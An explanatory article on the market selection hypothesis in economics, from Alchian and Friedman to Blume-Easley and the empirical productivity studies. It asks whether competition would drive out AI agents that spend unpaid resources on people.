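# The market selection hypothesis and what it implies for competition among AI agents

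## What the market selection hypothesis says

The market selection hypothesis is the claim in economics that competition leaves only profit-maximising firms, or only traders with the most accurate beliefs. As in natural selection, resources flow towards some ways of doing business and away from others, and given enough time the ways that attract resources account for nearly all market activity. Economists have used the claim since about 1950 to defend models in which every firm and investor calculates perfectly. They argue that if clumsy firms and misinformed traders disappear, a model loses little by leaving them out. The reasoning also applies to AI agents, which are programs that sell, buy, invest or produce with some independence from the people who run them. If competition removes whatever is unprofitable, it may also remove agents that spend resources on people.

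Economics influenced evolutionary theory first, since Darwin claimed inspiration from Malthus's essay on population. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) found only traces of evolutionary reasoning in economics before the Second World War. Blume and Easley, who started work on the subject in 1981, coined the phrase "market selection hypothesis" to ask whether markets redirect resources towards rational decision-makers.

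### Firms and traders

The version about firms grew out of a dispute over the standard theory of the firm. Critics objected that managers had neither the information nor the tools to calculate marginal cost and revenue, as profit maximisation requires. One answer was that the managers' reasoning does not matter, because the market sorts firms by their results. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, set a rather low standard for survival: "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." A firm has to do better only than its actual rivals, which may all be mediocre.

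Stephen Enke made a stronger claim a year later. Where firms compete actively, he argued, only those that have optimised their position almost or completely, by luck or by skill, will survive in the long run, so an economist can make predictions as if every firm knew how to maximise its profit. Milton Friedman tied the process to capital in 1953. A business whose conduct happens to match profit maximisation gains the resources to expand, he argued, while other businesses lose resources and need outside support to keep going. The as-if argument is that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit because only well-adapted firms survive. This argument needs Enke's claim, because Alchian's is too weak to support it. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection*, a dictionary entry on the subject, that selection can work only on the types of behaviour already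 present in the economy, so if no firm maximises profit, competition cannot pick out one that does.

The version about traders concerns their beliefs and how those beliefs affect prices. In a clear early statement from 1964, Paul Cootner argued that when traders hold many different forecasts, any group that forecasts stock prices consistently better than average will accumulate wealth. Its forecasts then weigh more heavily in the market, and the price moves closer to the true value. Eugene Fama argued in 1965 that price bubbles may never form if enough sophisticated traders can recognise when a share is rising above its intrinsic value. This is a less direct case of the same idea, since Fama assumes the sophisticated traders are already in place and does not explain how they got their money.

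The trader version underlies the efficient-markets hypothesis, the view that asset prices reflect the available information, and is one reason economists use models in which everyone's expectations are correct. In *The Market Selection Hypothesis*, a lecture summary, Beker writes that without this version economic theory would have little to justify describing real markets with models in which all traders share the same beliefs.

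The capital market connects the two versions of the hypothesis. A firm that makes losses can run out of retained earnings or fail to raise money from investors. If all investors had correct expectations and could buy a claim on every possible future state of the world, they would never fund a badly run firm, and selection among firms would be instant. If some investors are mistaken, they may fund such firms until their own money runs out. Whether the firms survive then depends on whether those investors do, which is the question about traders.

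### The ingredients of selection

Selection requires that the members of a population differ, that their differences persist or pass on, and that some variants grow faster than others. Alchian proposed an economic counterpart for each part of the biological theory: innovation for mutation, imitation for genetic heredity, and positive profits for natural selection.

Variation is the easiest to find in a market. Firms try different prices, techniques and forms of organisation, and traders hold different forecasts. Some of this variation is accidental. Alchian noted that a firm that copies a successful rival badly may end up with a useful new feature, which others will then try to copy.

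Inheritance is harder to identify in markets. Firms imitate one another's practices, but often copy them poorly. A firm that reinvests its profits can grow while keeping its own habits, without needing to copy another firm. Economists call this a retained-earnings dynamic. Similarly, traders keep their way of forecasting while their wealth rises or falls. Blume and Easley studied this reallocation of wealth and left out what traders learn from one another. They acknowledged that the biological metaphor fails here and called the search for a counterpart to genetic transmission "opaque".

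They left out imitation partly because trading may be much faster than learning in well-developed financial markets, in which case changes in wealth should matter most. In a small, slow market such as housing in Ithaca, New York, people may learn from each other faster than they trade, so the spread of ideas is likely to shape the long run. Software complicates the comparison because a developer can copy a program exactly and run the copy elsewhere. An exact copy is much closer to biological inheritance than one manager's impression of another's methods.

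Market selection requires firms to differ in their practices, keep those practices over time, and grow at unequal rates. Profits and losses cause the unequal growth by expanding the capital behind some practices and shrinking the capital behind others. If firms differed in profitability but changed their practices at random every year, some would do better than others each year, but no practice would become more common.

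### Survival, vanishing and shares

A trader's wealth share is the fraction of the market's total wealth that the trader holds, and a type's share is the sum of the shares of all traders of that type. A trader vanishes if the trader's share tends to zero as time goes to infinity. The simplest convention counts every trader who does not vanish as a survivor.

Definitions of survival differ slightly. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025), which studies learning algorithms that trade against each other, defines a survivor as an agent whose wealth share never falls below some fixed positive level. Blume and Easley (2008) use consumption instead of wealth, in an economy whose total resources stay within fixed bounds. Their definition is less strict because a trader survives if consumption keeps returning to some positive level, however long the periods of low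 consumption in between. They call a survivor "negligible" if the dates when consumption reaches such a level make up a zero fraction of all dates in the long run.

Market selection can be slow. Suppose two types of firm start with 100 units of capital each, and one grows at a constant 5% a year while the other grows at a constant 3%. After t years, the slower type's share of total capital is 1 / (1 + (1.05/1.03)^t).

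| Years | Capital at 5% | Capital at 3% | Share of the 5% type | Share of the 3% type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 163 | 134 | 54.8% | 45.2% |
| 50 | 1,147 | 438 | 72.3% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 1,922 | 87.2% | 12.8% |

After ten years an observer might not notice any change. The slower-growing type still holds more than a quarter of the capital after fifty years, and its share drops below 1% only after about 239 years. Yet it vanishes in the technical sense, because the ratio of its capital to its rival's keeps halving every 36 years.

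The slower type's capital also never shrinks, and by year 100 it is nineteen times what it was at the start. A type vanishes when its share tends to zero, so in a growing economy it can vanish while growing richer. In an economy of fixed size, the amount it holds must tend to zero too. Alchian's firms, by contrast, "disappear" when they make losses and close. A small bakery that covers its costs for a century has survived in Alchian's sense, even if its share of the bread market has dwindled to almost nothing.

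Constant growth rates are a strong assumption. As capital moves from one type to the other, prices and therefore profit rates can change, so the gap may widen, close or reverse.

### Competence and what the owner does with the proceeds

The two types in the table need not differ in how well they are run. A firm that funds its growth only from its own earnings grows at a rate equal to its return on capital multiplied by the fraction of that return it reinvests. A firm that earns 10% and reinvests half of it grows at 5%. An equally capable firm that earns 10%, reinvests 30% of it and pays the rest to its owners grows at 3%. A more capable firm that earns 12% but reinvests only a quarter of it also grows at 3%, so it loses share to the firm growing at 5%.

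So "survival" combines two questions. One is whether a market rewards competence, so that capital accumulates with those who make good products at low cost or forecast well. The other is whether it rewards how owners use the proceeds, particularly reinvesting them rather than spending them. An investor who draws large dividends for thirty years may have got exactly what she wanted from the firm, even though its share of the industry fell throughout.

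Economists who study traders separate accuracy from patience by giving each trader two rules. A savings rule, which reflects the trader's patience, fixes the fraction of wealth the trader invests at each date. A portfolio rule, which reflects the trader's beliefs, fixes how the trader divides that investment among assets. In the formal analysis in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006), survival depends on both beliefs and discount factors, the weights that traders put on next period relative to this one. A trader with entirely accurate beliefs can therefore still fail to survive by consuming too much. The popular form of the hypothesis, that markets weed out the foolish, concerns only competence and holds without qualification only when the rivals save at the same rate.

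### The roles an AI agent may play

Whether any of this applies to an AI agent depends on its economic role, which determines what grows and who decides how much to reinvest. There are four roles to consider.

When an AI agent is sold as a product, it gains users if buyers prefer it to other systems. The revenue goes to the developer, so the agent accumulates no wealth of its own. The developer also decides which of the agent's traits the next version keeps. An agent that pleases buyers can therefore spread even if it would manage money badly.

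An AI agent may instead be a firm that sells its services, pays for its computing from the revenue and keeps the surplus to expand. Friedman's argument then applies with few changes. The agent's reinvestment rate, the share of what it earns or produces that goes into its own growth, matters as much as its skill.

An agent acting as a trader places wealth that it holds or manages on uncertain outcomes. This is the role with the most theory behind it, and programs already fill it on a large scale. Easley and colleagues cite evidence that automated algorithms dominate both stock exchanges and trading strategies, and that advertising auctions dominated by bidding algorithms represent more than 1% of US GDP. The money in such markets usually belongs to someone other than the agent. An advertiser is likely to replace a bidding program that wastes its budget well before going bankrupt, so human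 decisions can remove a bad program faster than the gradual shift of wealth to better traders would.

The last role is equipment that makes more equipment, such as robots that build robots or AI systems that design and run the factories that make their own chips. The physical stock of machines grows, and a type of machine gains share if a larger part of its output goes into making more of its own type. Buyers need not be involved at every step. Competence here means output per machine, and the reinvestment rate is the fraction of that output used to make more machines rather than left for people to use.

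One system can fill more than one of these roles. A trading program that a software company licenses to investors is both a product and a trader on the exchange, and it may do well in one role while failing in the other.

### Human-serving agents

A human-serving agent is an AI agent that spends resources on people beyond what anyone pays or rewards it for. Nearly every commercial AI system serves people in the ordinary sense, because somebody pays for the service, but paid service does not meet this definition. A tutoring agent that charges for a lesson and teaches it well is earning its revenue, and selection among firms or products should favour it for doing so. If the same agent also gives free lessons to pupils who cannot pay, and gets no fees or other return for them, the computing time is a cost and those lessons make it a human-serving agent.

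In practice, it is not always easy to tell how much an agent's generosity costs it. Free lessons may bring in paying pupils later, in which case they are partly advertising, and only the spending that is never recovered counts as a cost. Donors may cover the cost. A developer may have trained the agent with a reward for generosity, so that the same behaviour earns reward in training but costs money once the agent is in business. The agent's motives do not help to settle the question, since profits and losses depend on what it spends and earns. An agent that really cares about its users is at no disadvantage if its concern never costs it anything.

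Unpaid service falls under the second question about survival, which concerns proceeds. Two equally competent agents might each earn 5% a year on their capital. One reinvests everything. The other gives two percentage points of that return to people and gets nothing back in sales, cheaper inputs or donations, so it grows at 3%. The table above shows what happens to their shares.

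## Do surviving firms maximise profit?

A firm that grows at 5% a year will leave behind one that grows at 3% only if nothing disturbs those rates. Prices, luck and the conduct of rivals can all disturb them. The as-if argument therefore needs more than the ingredients of selection, which are that firms differ, keep their practices and grow at unequal rates. It rests on three further premises:

1. At least one firm makes the decisions that maximise profit, whether by calculation or by accident.
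2. The profit-maximising way of deciding goes on earning more than the others as the market changes.
3. Selection works faster than costs, tastes and technology change.

If these hold as well, the surviving firms maximise profit. But economists use the argument to defend models of competitive equilibrium, in which supply equals demand at prices that no single firm can influence. That defence also requires an economy of surviving firms to settle into such an equilibrium. Blume and Easley (2002) found in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* that the survivors can maximise profit even when the economy does not settle into a competitive equilibrium.

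### Alchian's weaker claim

Alchian, following the economist Gerhard Tintner, concluded that "maximum profit" can describe a result but cannot guide a decision made under uncertainty. Under uncertainty each action has a range of possible profits, and the ranges of different actions overlap. Suppose one product could earn between 8 and 12, and another anything from a loss of 20 to a profit of 50. A manager can't know beforehand which will earn more, and can only choose the range of profits they prefer.

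He then asked how much an economist could predict if nobody had any foresight. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road has the stations can predict where people will still be travelling later, even though none of them planned it. If the stations move to a different road, the pattern of traffic changes without any traveller changing direction.

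Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose real wages rise and every businessman says in a survey that he will not adjust his workforce. The firms that already use less labour per unit of capital will still have lower costs, so they will be more likely to survive. The industry's average use of labour falls even though no manager cut jobs in response to the higher wage.

Survival by luck can also be mistaken for skill. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. If their heirs continued the game, about a dozen pairs would remain after a thousand years. So a firm's survival for a century is not evidence of good management unless one knows how many firms started and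 how large their risks were.

Alchian thought real managers mostly imitate one another and proceed by trial and error, rather than acting at random. Conventional mark-ups and "proper" advertising budgets are copies of what seemed to work for someone else. Trial and error leads to the best position only if a manager can tell whether each trial succeeded and if every step is an improvement. Alchian compared the manager to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of its own rock but may first have to go down to reach the top of the mound.

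On this account, an economist can predict which way a tax or a wage rise will push an industry. Alchian thought the economist might be "pushing his luck too far" by adding that the industry will converge on the optimum.

### The step to maximum profit

Enke, whose criticism Alchian had acknowledged in his paper, thought that competition closes the gap between positive and maximum profit by lowering the price. Suppose three groups of bakeries can produce a loaf for 70, 80 and 90 pence, including a normal return on the owners' capital, and a loaf sells for a pound, so all three groups make money. If the bakeries that can produce for 70 pence keep expanding, the price falls below 90 pence and then below 80, until only the bakeries with the lowest costs break even.

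If a better oven would bring the cost down to 60 pence but nobody has tried it, the price stops falling at 70. Every surviving bakery then looks efficient beside those that closed, but none of them maximises profit. Enke's argument gives no reason why the best technique should already be in use. The price also stops falling early if the bakeries with the lowest costs cannot expand, or if their owners do not want to. Alchian had rejected the step from survival to maximum profit even for perfect competition, where he thought that treating positive and maximum profit as the same concealed an important difference behind "a very implausible assumption".

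Friedman granted that firms cannot deliberately maximise profit in advance when the future is uncertain. This was less of a problem for him because he judged theories by their predictions, so an assumption about managers could be false and still useful. According to an essay on Econlib, an economics website, readers have since interpreted Alchian through Friedman's wider claim.

That may be why two quite different groups now admire the article. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of Alchian's early career, recounts that evolutionary economists credit him with reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value the article as a defence of maximisation. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (Manne and Zywicki, 2014) combines the two readings, arguing that firms cannot act as rational maximisers but markets "adopt" the firms that fit, so economists can still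 make useful predictions. Alchian's text supports this conclusion for predictions about the direction of change, but it gives much less support to the assumption that an industry is efficient at any given moment.

### Penrose and Koopmans

Edith Penrose criticised the biological analogy itself in 1952. Animals compete because they produce more offspring than their surroundings can feed. Firms do not breed, so industries must become crowded for another reason, and the obvious one is that people enter them to make money. A theory that leaves out motives therefore gives no reason to expect fierce competition. Penrose added that people who want profits will try to change their environment as well as adapt to it. Firms advertise, lobby and buy up rivals. Alchian's illustration of a plant that happens to grow on the sunny side of a building leaves out this ability to change the environment.

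Her objection is strongest against Alchian's example of random travellers, which he offered only as an extreme case. He could reply that he assumed firms pursue profit and denied only that anyone could calculate the maximum. Her point that firms can change their environment is harder to answer, because a firm that can influence the price or its rivals' costs may survive for reasons other than low cost.

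In 1957 Tjalling Koopmans objected to how economists used the selection argument. If the belief in profit maximisation rests on a process that penalises other conduct, he wrote, "we should postulate that basis itself", because the process leads to maximisation only in some circumstances. The two assumptions can lead to different predictions. Suppose a fuel tax makes a fuel-saving machine the cheapest to run. If all firms maximise, they change machines as soon as it pays. If the change comes only through selection, firms that already own the machine grow while the others shrink. This may take decades, and it never happens if no firm owns the machine. An economist who simply assumes that firms maximise cannot tell whether the economy has reached that state or ever will.

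### Growth from profit: Winter and Nelson

In 1964, Sidney Winter examined the selection process itself. He thought Alchian had not explained how a successful practice lasts or spreads, as it must for selection to work. Winter developed the idea further in 1971, and he and Richard Nelson presented its best-known version in their 1982 book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*.

Their term for a lasting rule of conduct is a routine. A firm's routines cover such things as the technique it uses, how much it produces at a given price and how it sets its mark-up. The firm does not work these out afresh each year. It has them in much the way that an organism has genes, and the industry changes through a cycle that repeats each period:

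1. Each firm applies its routines to the capital it has, which determines its output and its costs.
2. The firm sells its output and makes a profit or a loss.
3. A profitable firm adds to its capital, and a firm that makes losses shrinks.
4. Some firms search for better routines, by trying something new or by copying others. A firm that is doing well enough has little reason to search, whereas one in trouble does.
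5. The next period begins with a new distribution of capital and a few altered routines.

No firm in this cycle solves a maximisation problem, yet the industry can reach the same outcome as if firms did. Suppose a product sells for 1 and firms choose between a technique that costs 0.90 a unit and one that costs 0.94. Money spent on the cheaper technique earns 11.1% a period, against 6.4% for the other. If all firms reinvest everything and 1% of capital starts with the cheaper technique, its share of capital reaches 50% after about 106 periods and 99% after about 212. Search speeds this up, because firms that use the more expensive technique can copy the cheaper one.

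The result depends on two conditions that Blume and Easley identify in Nelson and Winter's model: prices are fixed, and all firms have access to the same technology. With fixed prices, the cheaper technique stays more profitable however many firms adopt it. Because technology is shared, no firm is protected by its own process or product, so firms differ only in how well they decide. Together these conditions ensure that one way of running a firm is the fittest in all circumstances. Firms run that way then grow from retained earnings until they make up the whole industry.

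Search matters too, because someone first has to find the cheaper technique. If every firm stopped looking once it covered its costs, the industry could settle on the technique that costs 0.94. Winter's 1971 article therefore includes an "innovating remnant" of firms that keep trying new methods even when they are doing well.

Nelson and Winter knew that the result depended largely on fixed prices. One problem they listed with the evolutionary defence of standard theory was that the ranking of decision rules by profitability may change with market conditions. They did not work out what happens when it does.

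### When prices move with capital

Blume and Easley's 2002 paper models an economy in which each capitalist owns one firm and can neither borrow nor invest in anyone else's. Each firm buys inputs with last period's revenue and sells the output one period later. It follows a decision rule that may or may not maximise profit with the money available.

The claim that surviving firms maximise profit holds up fairly well here. Suppose two owners are equally patient, and one firm always earns at least as much as the other on the same amount of money. If its lead also keeps returning to at least some fixed percentage, the less profitable firm's share of capital tends to zero. Blume and Easley then gave all owners the same discount factor, because an impatient owner's firm can lose share however well it is run.

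Price changes can help a firm survive as well as ruin it. If two equally patient owners are each the only producer of some good that consumers need, neither can drive the other out, however badly one of them runs the business. As the worse firm shrinks, its good becomes scarce and the price rises until the firm is profitable again.

The same feedback can prevent an economy from settling down. In one example, two firms buy the same input and sell everything one period later. From each unit of input, Firm 1 makes 1 unit of good x and 0.1 of good y, and Firm 2 makes 0.001 of x and 1 of y. A parameter ρ measures how readily consumers substitute one good for the other. When ρ is close to 1 the goods are nearly interchangeable, and when it is very negative people want them in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If R is Firm 1's share of all retained earnings, outputs are

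x = R + 0.001(1 − R) and y = 0.1R + (1 − R),

and Firm 1's share in the next period is

R × (x^(ρ−1) + 0.1y^(ρ−1)) / (x^ρ + y^ρ).

In competitive equilibrium with ρ at −3, Firm 1 would hold a steady 53% of retained earnings. If each firm instead starts with half, the formula gives Firm 1 shares of 61%, 39%, 84%, 36%, 88% and 43% in the next six periods. When Firm 1 has too much money, it produces so much x that the price of x collapses and the firm makes a loss. Firm 2 then has the money to overproduce y in the following period.

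Both firms maximise profit on the money they have, and both survive, so the claim about survivors is true. The claim about equilibrium is false, because the economy never reaches the best mix of goods. The swings die out when ρ is above about −1.49 and persist when it is lower. At that threshold, a 10% rise in the relative price of one good reduces its relative consumption by only about 4%, which is much more typical of goods that people use together than of rival brands.

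With more firms, efficient producers can disappear altogether. Blume and Easley's second example has four firms, of which Firms 1 and 2 are the efficient pair. Giving about 89% of the input to Firm 1 and 11% to Firm 2 would produce as much x as giving it all to Firm 3, and more y. A different split between Firms 1 and 2 does better than Firm 4 in the same way.

The table below compares the four firms under two sets of prices. The input always costs 1. In the first case, prices stay at equilibrium, about 0.905 for x and 0.955 for y. In the second, which is invented to show the mechanism, x sells for 2 and y for 0.2 in one period, and the prices swap in the next. The last two columns show what one unit of money becomes after two periods if the firm reinvests all its revenue.

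| Firm | x per unit of input | y per unit of input | Steady prices | Swinging prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 1.08 |

Inefficient firms fall behind when prices are steady, but when prices swing, specialists suffer most because growth compounds. Firm 1, for example, doubles its money in a good period and then loses 60% of it, which leaves it with 80% of what it started with. Firm 4 makes some of each good, so it always has something to sell at a high price.

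In Blume and Easley's simulations, Firm 4 survives when ρ is below about −1.78, and only the two inefficient firms survive when it is below about −7.64. A new firm that discovers Firm 1's technique in an economy of Firms 3 and 4 can lose everything, even if it starts with a third of the capital. But if Firms 1 and 2 merged and divided their money sensibly between the two techniques, they would drive out the others.

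The example assumes goods that consumers can hardly substitute for one another, and it leaves out financial markets. With such markets, investors who foresaw next period's prices would not put money into a firm that was about to flood its market, so the swings could not persist. If some investors are mistaken, which firms survive again depends on which investors survive.

### When firms can be unlucky

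These firms face no risk. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) studies firms whose earnings vary at random. Each firm has a cash reserve. Its owner may withdraw money at any time, and the firm fails when the reserve reaches zero.

Dutta and Radner define a firm's profit as the expected value of all future withdrawals from it, discounted at the market rate of interest. If profit meant earnings, an owner who maximised it would never withdraw anything, because withdrawals only bring failure closer, and investors would never see a return.

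Each extra pound left in the reserve adds less protection against a run of losses than the one before, while a pound withdrawn is always worth a pound. At some level of the reserve, which Dutta and Radner call b*, the next pound is worth no more inside the firm than outside it. An owner who maximises profit withdraws everything above b* at once and nothing below it. Because the reserve never grows beyond b*, a long enough run of losses will wipe it out, and given unlimited time such a run is certain to happen.

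By their formulas, if a firm expects to earn £1 million a year, with a standard deviation of £2 million, and the interest rate is 5%, the best ceiling for its reserve is about £8.4 million. A firm that starts at that ceiling lasts about 121 years on average, and its owner's expected withdrawals are worth £20 million today.

Another owner has the same business and the same starting reserve but withdraws a steady £500,000 a year and leaves the rest in the firm. The probability that a firm of this kind never fails is

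1 − exp(−2(m − w)y / s),

where m is expected earnings, w the rate of withdrawal, y the starting reserve and s the variance of earnings. For this owner it comes to about 88%. The withdrawals are worth at most £10 million, however, so the chance of lasting for ever costs the owner at least half the value of the firm.

Dutta and Radner show that if firms differ in productivity, investors may still back an owner who gives up so much profit. When the most productive firms cannot absorb all the money on offer, the market return settles below what those firms could pay. Such a firm can pay investors the market return and have money left over, which its owner can use to build a larger reserve.

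This room for firms that don't maximise profit disappears if anyone can copy the most productive technology instantly and without limit, because investors then put money only into firms that do. Even a short delay in copying restores some of the room. A takeover might also remove an owner who hoards cash, though Dutta and Radner point out that takeovers are expensive and may only limit the hoarding.

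When new firms keep entering, the firms that can last for ever accumulate, while profit-maximising firms eventually fail and are replaced. In the long run almost none of the surviving firms maximises profit, but this can take a very long time. Suppose ten profit-maximising firms like the one above enter each year, together with one firm that will never fail. About 1,200 profit-maximising firms would then be in business at any time, and the firms that never fail would take about 1,200 years to equal them in number.

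The result also concerns the number of firms rather than the capital they hold. Dutta and Radner mention a model of product competition by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim at survival come to make up most of the population, while the few remaining maximisers hold most of the wealth. Nelson and Winter use profit to mean earnings, so an owner who maximised it would have no reason to take money out. Dutta and Radner note that maximisers would therefore win in a fully rational version of Nelson and Winter's model.

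### When firms can hurt each other

In a small market, a firm's output affects its rivals' profits, so the firm can survive by damaging them. In a large market this effect is almost zero. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm with market power may give up some of its own profit and still improve its position, provided that its profit-maximising competitors lose more than it does. Its chance of survival is lower than if it had maximised profit, but higher than theirs. He called such conduct "spiteful".

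Suppose, for example, that two firms share a market in which the price is 100 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If each firm maximises its profit given what the other produces, each makes 30 units, the price is 40, and each earns a profit of 900. The table shows what happens if one of them, Firm A, expands.

| Output of A | Output of B | Price | Profit of A | Profit of B |
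|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 800 | 600 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 45 | 30 | 25 | 675 | 450 |

When Firm A raises its output to 40, its own profit falls by 100 and Firm B's falls by 300. If a bank will renew the loan of only the more profitable firm, B closes, although it was maximising its profit until A expanded. B can limit the damage by cutting its output to 25, its best response to A's 40. B's profit then rises to 625, but A's rises to 1,000, so the gap between them widens. A could earn about 1,056 by cutting its own output to 32.5, so it is still not maximising its profit, but that cut would also raise B's profit.

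Both firms in the table sell at the same price and have the same unit cost, so the difference between their profits is the margin per unit multiplied by the difference in their outputs. Whenever the price is above cost, the firm that produces more earns more. If firms survive or attract imitators by earning more than each other, each has a reason to outproduce the other until the price falls to cost. Neither then cuts its output, because doing so would put it behind its rival. In the last row, B cuts its output from 45 to 30 and its profit rises from 0 to 450, but A's rises to 675.

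The outcome in which both firms make 45 units is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no firm can spread by behaving differently and doing better than the rest. Biologists first defined the idea for very large populations, in which one individual's behaviour does not affect the average. Schaffer's earlier paper, *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended the definition to small populations and found that stable behaviour there includes lowering competitors' payoffs as well as raising one's own.

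This kind of spite benefits customers, since the price falls from 40 to 10. The price then equals cost, as the textbook predicts for perfect competition, even though the firms do not maximise their profits. An economist who assumed that the two survivors maximised profit would expect a price of 40.

The effect fades as the number of firms grows. If 99 firms each maximised profit in the same market, they would produce 89.1 units in total. The price falls to cost at 90 units, so spite can change very little. The effect also depends on which firms a firm competes with for finance. A lender that must choose between A and B prefers A, which earns 800 to B's 600. A lender that can also finance firms in other industries may prefer those that still earn 900, and may then lend to neither A nor B.

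## How quickly real markets remove firms, and whether costly motives survive

In the models so far, the assumptions determine how quickly a firm that does worse than its rivals loses ground. Economists have estimated this rate for real firms from census records and company accounts, and most of their estimates are low.

### Productivity gaps that last

If selection were fast, factories that make the same product would be about equally productive, because the less productive ones would have closed or caught up. Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, reported in a 2011 survey that almost all studies find large and lasting differences. Economists usually measure total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given amount of labour, machinery and materials. In narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant more productive than 90% of its industry made, on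 average, 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as a plant more productive than only 10%.

A gap of that size should not last if firms grow from retained earnings. Suppose both plants pay the same for inputs and sell at a price that just covers the weaker plant's costs. The stronger plant then earns 92% on its spending each period. If it reinvests everything and the price holds, it is 26 times as large after five periods. The price would fall long before then, as in Enke's argument, and the weaker plant would have to improve or close. Since the gaps last, either they overstate the differences in cost or something slows the movement of capital.

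Part of the gap comes from how productivity is measured. If an hour worked by an experienced technician counts the same as an hour worked by a trainee, a plant with better staff looks more productive than it is. In *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, Fox and Smeets (2011) added workers' experience, schooling and pay to the calculation, and the gap between the best and worst firms narrowed. Better staff usually cost more, so a firm that employs them may not be much more profitable than its rivals.

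### Selection by profit

Prices also distort the comparison. Two sawmills might each spend £100 on inputs. Mill A makes 110 boards and sells them for £1 each. Mill B makes 100 boards but sells them for £1.15 each, perhaps because it is the only mill near a large building site. Mill A is more efficient, but an economist who sees only revenue would conclude that Mill B is more productive, because it takes in £115 to Mill A's £110.

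Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, avoided this problem by studying industries in which they could observe each plant's prices and quantities separately. Plants with high physical productivity, meaning more units from the same inputs, tended to charge low prices, while plants with high revenue productivity tended to charge high ones. Earlier studies that linked revenue productivity to survival had therefore mixed up the opposing effects of technical efficiency and demand, and had understated the effect of efficiency. Demand strongly influenced which plants survived, even among makers of nearly identical products.

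Real markets select firms by profit, as Alchian assumed. A plant can be profitable because it is efficient or because its customers will pay more, so a less efficient plant in a good location can outlast a more efficient one.

Demand also seems to protect incumbents from newcomers. New plants start out much smaller than established ones, and the gap takes well over a decade to close. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2011), in *The Slow Growth of New Plants*, found this pattern even among makers of commodity-like goods, where new plants were as technically efficient as old ones. An efficient newcomer may thus spend many years building up its customers before it takes much business from competitors.

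### How closely growth follows productivity

A firm can lose market share without closing, so economists also look at whether more productive firms grow faster. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, examined 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States between 2000 and 2007. They first split each industry's productivity growth into two parts, one from firms improving and one from workers moving to more productive firms. Only the second part reflects selection.

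To see how the split works, suppose two firms each employ half of an industry's workers. Firm A produces 100 per worker and Firm B produces 80, so the industry average is 90. A year later A produces 106 and B 82, and A employs 52% of the workers. The average has risen by 4.48. The firms' own improvements, weighted by their average shares of workers over the two years, account for 4.04 of this, and the shift of workers towards A accounts for the other 0.44, or about 10%.

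Dosi and colleagues found figures of about that size or smaller. They also calculated the share of the variation in firms' sales growth that productivity could account for. A share of 100% would mean that a firm's productivity fully determined its growth. The table gives the share for the median industry in each country.

| Country | Firms | Productivity growth due to shifts between firms | Yearly sales growth explained by productivity | Growth over several years explained by productivity |
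|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 15,371 | 10% | 19% | about 10% |
| Germany | 7,296 | −1% | 18% | about 15% |
| United Kingdom | 10,428 | 6% | 14% | about 10% |
| United States | 3,049 | 9% | 15% | about 15% |

The negative figure for Germany means that workers moved slightly towards less productive firms. Selection looked no stronger in the United States and Britain, which have more market-oriented economies, than in France and Germany.

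Almost all of the effect on growth came from changes in productivity. A firm whose productivity rose by 10% had sales growth about two percentage points higher that year. If its productivity then stayed at the new level, the growth advantage disappeared the following year. The firm kept the extra 2% of sales, but it did not have the constant growth advantage that lets one type of firm pull ahead for ever. Firms that were permanently more productive than their rivals were mostly about the same size as them.

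Three limitations weaken these results somewhat. Dosi and colleagues could not tell whether a firm that left their data had closed or had merely stopped reporting, so their figures leave out selection through closure. They measured productivity by value added per worker, which, as with the sawmills, can confuse efficiency with price. Their industries are also broad, and they suggest that this may hide selection within smaller segments, since a Fiat 500 does not compete with a Ferrari. On the other hand, they expected the most likely statistical errors to exaggerate the link between productivity and growth.

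Selection was somewhat stronger among firms with fewer than 250 employees. Movement between firms accounted for a larger share of productivity growth among these firms than among large ones in 18 of 20 British industries and 10 of 11 American ones, but in only about half of the French and German ones.

An earlier study, *Corporate performances and market selection* (Secchi and colleagues, 2010), found that more efficient Italian and French industrial firms earned higher profits year after year, but that growth had little connection with either productivity or profit. The owners of the more efficient firms apparently used much of their extra profit for something other than growth, which may be why growth follows productivity so loosely.

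### A weaker response in the United States

The strength of selection may also change over time. In the United States, the pace at which jobs move from shrinking businesses to growing ones has fallen in recent decades. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2020) found that this happened because businesses respond less to changes in their own productivity and demand, even though those changes have become larger. A business that becomes more productive now adds fewer workers than it once would have, and one that falls behind sheds fewer. The paper also found suggestive evidence that the weaker response had held back economy-wide productivity.

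In the 2018 version of the paper, Decker and colleagues estimated that the response among young high-technology firms after 2000 was about two thirds of its 1990s peak across the economy, and about half in manufacturing. If the response halves, so does the difference in growth between strong and weak firms. In the earlier example of firms growing at 5% and 3% a year, raising the slower rate to 4% would increase the time the slower type takes to fall below 1% of total capital from about 239 years to about 480.

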